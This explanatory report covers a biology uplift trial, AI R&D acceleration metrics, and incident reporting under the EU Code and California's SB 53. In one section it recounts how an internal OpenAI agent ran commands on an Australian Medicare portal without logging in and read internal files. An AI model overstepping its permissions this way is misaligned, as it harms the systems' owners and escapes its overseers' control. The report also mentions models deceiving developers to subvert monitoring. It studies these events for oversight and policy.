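An endpoint is the result on which a trial compares its groups. The primary endpoint, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The secondary endpoints were success on each of these tasks and on a fourth, measuring RNA. The remaining task, handling small volumes of liquid, was a warm-up. After the sessions ended, but before they knew the results by group, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing a virus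 to a fifth of its original value, to allow for the limited supplies they had given participants.

### Nine completions

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

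In a companion survey, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. The predicted gain of 15 points lies well outside the interval, so the trial is good evidence against that forecast. It is much weaker evidence about the ratio of the success rates, because the data are consistent even with a model doubling novices' chances of success.

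The two percentages reflect only nine people who finished. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead, with a ratio of 1.18.

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, or about 14 and 31 completions. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise completion from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent, and the trial would have missed an increase of that size about two times in three. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would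 have needed 13, or 16.9 per cent, for a statistically significant result under the trial's own test.

### "No uplift" and "some uplift" from the same data

An analyst can honestly report that the trial found no uplift if they use the primary endpoint, or some uplift if they look at the tasks individually.

| Endpoint | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
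| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| Warm-up | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |

People with models did better on every task except assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The clearest gain was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks. A common correction would require a P value below 0.0125, so the difference would no longer be significant. Leaving out the people who dropped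 out also weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

The second analyst could also cite a calculation that Hong and colleagues added after seeing the data. It pools all five tasks, so that the results on each inform the estimates for the others, and allows for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task it gives a ratio of about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that models help at all. (The upper limit matches that of the primary endpoint only by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together it gives 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Because there were only nine completions, the calculation gives them little weight and relies more on the tasks on which models seemed to help. This reliance is reasonable if models help about equally across tasks, but less so if assembling DNA is an exception.

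The models look even more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The result also depends on which steps are counted, and the 22 leave out the registered milestone for producing a virus, which the two groups reached almost equally often (13.0 per cent with models and 13.2 without).

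Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures, but were associated with a modest benefit. The evidence for this benefit is stronger for getting started and growing cells than for finishing the whole sequence, which matters most for a weapon.

Models help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This ratio measures the accuracy of answers and cannot be compared directly with laboratory success rates, but the contrast suggests that much of the help does not carry over to the laboratory.

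### Bottleneck tests and threat simulations

The two readings of the trial correspond to two ways of testing a model against a biological threshold. A bottleneck test measures whether the model helps people past one obstacle, such as getting materials or working out why a procedure failed, significantly better than other resources do. In a threat simulation, people attempt the whole chain of steps, or a safe substitute for it. The trial's individual tasks resemble bottleneck tests. Its primary endpoint is closer to a threat simulation, but only a partial one, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies or join the tasks into one project.

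Success rates on separate bottlenecks can be misleading about how many people complete the full sequence. If success at one core task were independent of success at another, multiplying the three rates would give completion rates of 2.0 per cent with models and 1.2 per cent without, a ratio of 1.6. That would be about one or two completions in the first group and one in the second, but there were four with models and five without. The same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks, and nobody could try to produce a virus before they had grown cells. The bottleneck results therefore understate how often people complete the sequence. They also show better results with models, while the full sequence shows slightly better results without them. With so few completions, this reversal could be due to chance.

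The Forum's members broadly share a threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum recommends bottleneck tests as indicators for this threshold. Because a person who has learned how to do something may still lack a laboratory or materials, it advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence and treats the threshold mainly as a signal for further assessment or safeguards.

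Nobody has defined "significantly". The trial would be fairly good evidence that the models of 2025 fell short if the word meant a gain of 10 percentage points in completing the core sequence, but it would not settle the question if the word meant a doubling of the success rate.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a handful of world-leading specialists.

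In 2026 Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached the first threshold, CB-1, but not the second. *CB Threat Models*, a digest of the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model had "likely crossed" CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. This evidence is indirect, because CB-1 concerns people with basic training, who may be less able than experts to use the same answer. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so. Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than those models, so it gets the same protections, including filters and controls on who may be exempt from them.

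The case that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 relies mostly on people's judgement of its work. Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic also cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

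These ratings are called uplift scores, but they are opinions about how useful an output is, made without a comparison group. Raters can also disagree widely, as the chemists did, and with so few of them, one person can change the overall result.

Another exercise gives some support to the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two teams with specialists in plant disease from the three without, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model, or the help in using it, seems to have made up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model added. The specialists were also not the world leaders that CB-2 refers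 to.

Anthropic also handled doubt differently in the two verdicts. When it was unsure about CB-1, it assumed that the model had crossed the threshold. In June, it called its CB-2 verdict on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" but still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It did respond to the doubt by adding restrictions on access to advanced biology, which it kept for Mythos 5.1.

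The newer wording of CB-2 made it easier to defend a finding that a model does not meet the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had previously focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Yet according to the June card, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A critic could reasonably have argued that this met the older threshold. That argument is weaker under the newer wording, because a model can help such a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist.

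A laboratory trial of novices with these models would be better evidence for CB-1, but no trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests developers run on each model are reliable. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost, and METR considers the supply of skilled staff a greater constraint than money. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they cannot do once anyone can download the model.

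### Designing a trial that finds little

A developer that wants a low uplift figure can get one without falsifying anything, most simply by giving the comparison group strong tools. In the hypothetical example above, letting that group use last year's model cuts the difference from 8 points to 3.

Trials also measure a smaller benefit when their participants use the model poorly. In the 2025 trial, 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. METR warns that trials may underestimate the real danger because an attacker could spend months learning to use a model well. People with more training could be a greater concern, and Anthropic's testers noticed that users who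 knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

Short time limits hide help with difficult tasks, because hardly anybody in either group finishes. On easier tasks they can exaggerate it. Half of the people with models had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45, so a trial that ended between those dates would have made a difference in speed look like a difference in ability. An all-or-nothing endpoint also hides help, because it ignores all progress short of the final step. Hong and colleagues had a good reason to use one, because a person who fails at any core task has not made a virus. Someone who wants an alarming figure can compare people who have the model with people who have no tools at all, and report whichever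 of many small steps shows the largest gain.

Allowing release whenever a trial finds no significant uplift would reward small trials. A better rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below a limit fixed in advance. With a limit of 2, the models in the 2025 trial would not have passed, since the interval for the core sequence reaches 2.62. Even if models made no difference and 6.6 per cent of people finished in both groups, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of meeting that limit. That is about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial with an easier endpoint would need fewer people, but would be weaker evidence of whether a novice could make a weapon.

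## Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

The biology trial compared what people achieved with and without a model. AI companies ask a similar question about their own staff, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared safeguards. Anthropic has made this speedup a safety criterion. Estimates of the speedup depend on whether researchers measure inputs, outputs, or the activity in between, such as the code that programmers write. AI has increased activity far more than finished products or their use. The best independent evidence comes from ordinary software development.

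### Ordinary software development

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

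The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These figures include unmerged requests and cover the 564 developers with at least three active months. The company's own measure, merged requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31, even though the company merged a smaller share of requests (85 per cent, down from 91). This measure includes months in which an engineer produced nothing, which presumably became rarer.

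Neither ratio isolates the effect of AI, because anything else that changed at the company also contributes. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's monthly requests before and after that developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied requests by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The gain was about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and grew from there. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

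These developers don't seem to have split their work into more requests, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and routine maintenance did not grow faster than other work. However, review did not keep up with the number of requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company could meet its target without noticing the decline in review or any such damage.

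A pull request is also not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of the work as well. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of AI use. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The first six rows of the table give the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

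| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Stage | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Activity | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | Activity | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | Activity | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Activity | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | Activity | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | Output | 1.3 times |
| Total use of new apps in their first three months | Outcome | No increase over time |

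The claim that AI raises coding activity by up to 180 per cent comes from the commits row. The last row uses separate data on four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally rose but downloads and ratings did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data do not show which explanation is correct. The data also exclude software that companies use only internally, which includes much of the code in AI research.

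Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort spent there, which means that a large supply of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with equal weights shows how strong the effect is:

Y = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

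Here X is the amount of incoming code, H is the human effort and Y is the result. All three start at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If the code doubles and the human effort stays the same, the result rises by 21 per cent. If the code increases without limit, the result rises by only 26 per cent.

### Anthropic's figures for code and productivity

AI developers could differ from other software companies because they have the newest models and staff who know them well. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is the share of lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. It excludes scripts and experimental code. With those included, Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more.

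The share of lines of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the remaining 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more now than they did then. The remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically and code by Claude that the company failed to attribute to it, so it is a poor measure of human work.

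In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate of 1.55 for "serial labor acceleration", which is roughly how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to get as much done. For research engineering alone, the estimate is 1.75.

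Outsiders have found much less AI-written code than Anthropic reports, though they count something different. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found traceable use of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study. Its methods flagged no pull requests from early 2024, which suggests that false alarms are rare. They would miss AI code that carries no trace, so the true share is probably higher. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent as typical of the industry.

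### The R&D Automation Index and the research intern

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's R&D Automation Index, which measures who leads the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

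Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

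The index omits both the speed and the value of the work. Suppose a company does the same 100 tasks as before at the same speed, and Claude also leads 35 minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted. If every task counts equally, Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, although the original work is no faster. This is an extreme case, but Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for work they would not otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs.

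OpenAI has a milestone described in words instead of an index. In September it announced reaching its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies a length of task but no success rate. OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours in October, so they probably fail at most tasks that take days. A system that often fails can still save time if its failures are easy to spot, but the milestone doesn't specify how much time OpenAI's researchers save. People also still choose what to research.

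### When automating 80 per cent does not double the speed

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job becomes when part of it speeds up. If a part that took a share f of the original time becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table shows four ways in which AI could "automate 80 per cent" of a research project that takes 100 hours without AI.

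| What AI does | Hours for AI's part | Hours for the rest | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours of the work, instantly | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 80 hours of the work, in 8 hours | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| The same, but people spend 25 more hours checking it | 8 | 45 | 53 | 1.9 |
| 80 per cent of the code, ten times as fast, where all coding took 50 hours | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.6 |

Automating 80 per cent of the original hours more than triples the speed unless it creates new work for people, as it does in the third row. In the last row, the 80 per cent refers to code, and the project speeds up much less because coding took only half the original time. Even if AI wrote its share instantly, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast. Claude's 80 per cent share of Anthropic's code is therefore compatible with research going less than twice as fast.

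The calculation assumes that people wait for one project to finish before starting another. If they run several at once, the number they can complete depends on the human time each one takes. The project in the third row needs 45 hours of human time, so the same staff could complete about 2.2 times as many projects, although each project is only 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic similarly argues that each researcher can now direct far more work. But it also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

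Deciding what to try next is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. A second Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. Leaving these decisions to the model would therefore improve some of them and make others worse.

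### Anthropic's criterion of a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety criterion for AI research is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The criterion depends on this result, not on the share of work that AI performs, so applying it requires a measure of progress and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

One measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The pace of progress is the number of points the best models gain in a year. Anthropic has scored its own models on this index, and one outside calculation from those scores estimated that Mythos Preview brought about half a year's normal progress in two months. That is about three times the usual pace, but a jump at a single release is not a sustained change and could have causes other than AI.

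The effect of AI is the ratio of the actual pace to the pace without it:

acceleration due to AI = actual pace / pace without AI

Suppose progress speeds up from 10 to 20 points a year, but more chips and staff would have raised it to 14 without AI. AI has then multiplied the pace by 20/14, or about 1.4, so the criterion is not met even though the pace has doubled. Comparing the current pace with the earlier one can also understate AI's effect. If research were getting harder and the pace would have fallen to 6 without AI, an actual pace of 12 would mean that AI had doubled it, although the chart would show only a slight rise from 10.

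Nobody can observe how fast AI research would go without AI, so any estimate of the speedup depends partly on judgement. Staff surveys are one source of evidence, but progress does not speed up in proportion to how fast researchers work. If researchers work twice as fast with the same number of chips, more of their experiments will have to wait.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, found that the criterion had not been met. Five days earlier, the company had announced that its index had risen from under 1 to 26 per cent. Both can be true, because the index doesn't determine whether even the labour has doubled in speed, let alone the progress. Suppose the index shares are shares of the time the work used to take, with 26 per cent at AL4, 64 per cent at AL3 and 10 per cent at lower levels. If the AL4 work now takes no time and the AL3 work goes 1.5 times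 as fast, the work as a whole goes 1 / (0.10 + 0.64/1.5) ≈ 1.9 times as fast. If the AL3 work goes twice as fast, the work as a whole goes about 2.4 times as fast.

Requiring a sustained doubling protects against false alarms, but by the time the faster pace has held for several models in a row, the company has already been developing at that pace for months. The index responds sooner, and would be more useful as an early warning, like Google's alert thresholds, than as a test of whether the pace has doubled.

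### Choosing the higher or the lower figure

A developer benefits from a high figure when it wants to impress customers and investors, and from a low one when a safety criterion depends on the figure. Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so a report that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code is good advertising. A high figure also supports the company's public argument that governments and developers should prepare to slow AI development.

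Anthropic can publish both kinds of figure without saying anything false, as these answers to roughly the same question show.

| Measure of AI's effect at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Research staff's median estimate of their own output | 4 times |
| Redwood Research's estimate of the speed-up in labour | 1.55 times |
| Pace of progress attributable to AI, according to the system card | Short of a sustained doubling |

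The index also depends on the raters' discretion. About 64 per cent of the work is at AL3, and the line between close direction and supervision is not sharp. If slightly more generous raters moved a tenth of that work to AL4, the index would rise from 26 to about 32 per cent without any change in what Claude does. The acceleration criterion is easiest to adjust through the estimate of progress without AI. A developer that attributes a fast year to new chips or to its researchers' ideas will find a smaller effect of AI, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

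Publishing several measures together makes selective reporting harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set that includes the capital share of research spending, the part spent on equipment such as computers instead of staff. The set is also meant to help show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the work. Anthropic reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the portion used by AI-driven research. These figures measure inputs, so they don't show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. Business Today adds that the company considers them conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

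Nearly all such evidence comes from the developers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Outside review can reveal weak arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, though this does not show that the risk was high.

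METR later had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence it had to leave out. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

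## Incident counts and estimates of risk

People worry about faster AI research mainly because more capable models might do more damage. A safety criterion can refer directly to that damage, which is the last stage in the chain from inputs to outcomes. A regulator can count the harm that has occurred, or a developer can estimate the harm that might occur and set a limit on it. Counts are based on real events, but they come too late to prevent those events and are weak evidence about disasters that have never happened. Estimates can cover such disasters, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

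### Two definitions of a reportable incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how. Developers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model caused the disruption, or that there are reasonable grounds to suspect it did. The Code also covers serious harm to health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives a five-day deadline for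 a serious cybersecurity breach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the first report for any category is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's SB 53, which applies to models above its compute threshold, is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

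- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

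Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The law therefore does not cover most near misses. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. Under the EU Code, the theft would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days.

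| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, except in the deception category |
| Causation | Reasonable suspicion is enough | The harm must result from the event |
| Near misses | Possibly, as a serious breach | Only deception of the developer |
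| First report | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Later reports | Every four weeks, then a final report | Optional amendments |

The difference between the causation standards matters most when the facts are unclear. Suppose a power network fails while its operator is using an AI agent. Under the Code, the agent's developer has to report once it has reasonable grounds to suspect its model. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident, because nobody has shown that the model caused any deaths or injuries.

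### The Medicare portal breach under both rules

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It found that it could run commands on the portal's server without logging in. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

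According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of its models' past behaviour that it began after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at its address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff saw the message the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

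The breach does not count as an incident under SB 53, so it has no reporting deadline. It caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. The agent got around the portal's controls, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI or that the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk.

The breach counts as one incident under the EU Code if it was "serious", and people disagreed about whether it was. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the deputy prime minister called it "relatively minor", but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. If OpenAI had treated the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, its first report would have been due by 17 August, five days after the latest date on which it could have learned of the breach. Even the longest deadline,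 15 days, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

It is also doubtful whether the European rules cover this case, since the breach happened in Australia and involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. If they do, OpenAI would have had to report to the EU's AI Office. Neither the Code's deadlines nor California's 15-day rule is designed to make a developer warn the owner of a system its model has broken into.

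OpenAI has proposed a change that would bring such events closer to the scope of SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover near misses. The Medicare breach would qualify if internal program files count as confidential.

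California can also act against a developer without relying on a count of critical safety incidents. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### What a record without disasters shows

Even a complete count would be weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each trial, such as one run of an AI agent, has the same independent probability p of causing a disaster. The chance of seeing no disaster in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

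(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The formula makes it possible to work out how long a clean record has to be.

| Trials without a disaster | 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per trial |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Showing that the rate is below one in ten million therefore takes about thirty million trials without a disaster. One in ten million is then an upper bound rather than a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower. But the same record would also be unsurprising if the rate were just under the bound.

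A low bound on the risk per trial can still allow a high overall risk, because developers run so many trials. If the risk per trial equals the bound of 3/n, the expected number of disasters in the next n trials is 3, and the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent for any large n. A year without a disaster therefore cannot rule out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that a disaster is very likely in the next year if developers run the same number of trials.

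The calculation also assumes that future trials resemble past ones. A new model with new abilities may have a different p, so developers can learn little about it from its predecessors' runs. A flaw that affects one copy of an agent may affect every copy, so a thousand copies working on the same task are not independent trials.

Missed incidents weaken the bound further. If reviewers detect only a share d of the disasters, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d). Thirty million trials without a detected disaster would support a bound of one in ten million if reviewers detect every disaster, but only one in a million if they detect one in ten. People are likely to notice a disaster that kills thousands, though they may not trace it to an AI model. They can easily overlook smaller breaches. OpenAI did not discover the intrusion on the Medicare portal until it reviewed its old runs, and the Australian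 government had not noticed it either.

### Lowering the count

A developer can classify events narrowly and so lower its incident count without preventing any harm. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was about a "security vulnerability" in the portal, while Albanese spoke of unauthorised access by an AI agent. Both descriptions are accurate, but an event described the first way would usually be listed as a software fault, and one described the second way as an AI incident. Terms in the two sets of rules, such as "serious" and "materially increased", leave similar room for choice.

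A developer can also avoid looking for incidents. Both sets of deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so the 54 days between the Medicare breach and the date by which OpenAI had documented it would not have counted against the company. If a developer had never reviewed its old runs, no deadline would have applied. To prevent this, the EU Code requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and others a way to report incidents.

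SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

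Better detection raises the count, which can make developers that look carefully seem less safe. Suppose developer A's agents commit 10 breaches in a year and A finds nine of them, while developer B's agents commit 40 and B finds four. B reports fewer than half as many breaches as A, although its agents committed four times as many. Late disclosure also distorts counts over time. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would place the Medicare breach in September, when the government announced it, three months after the agent broke in.

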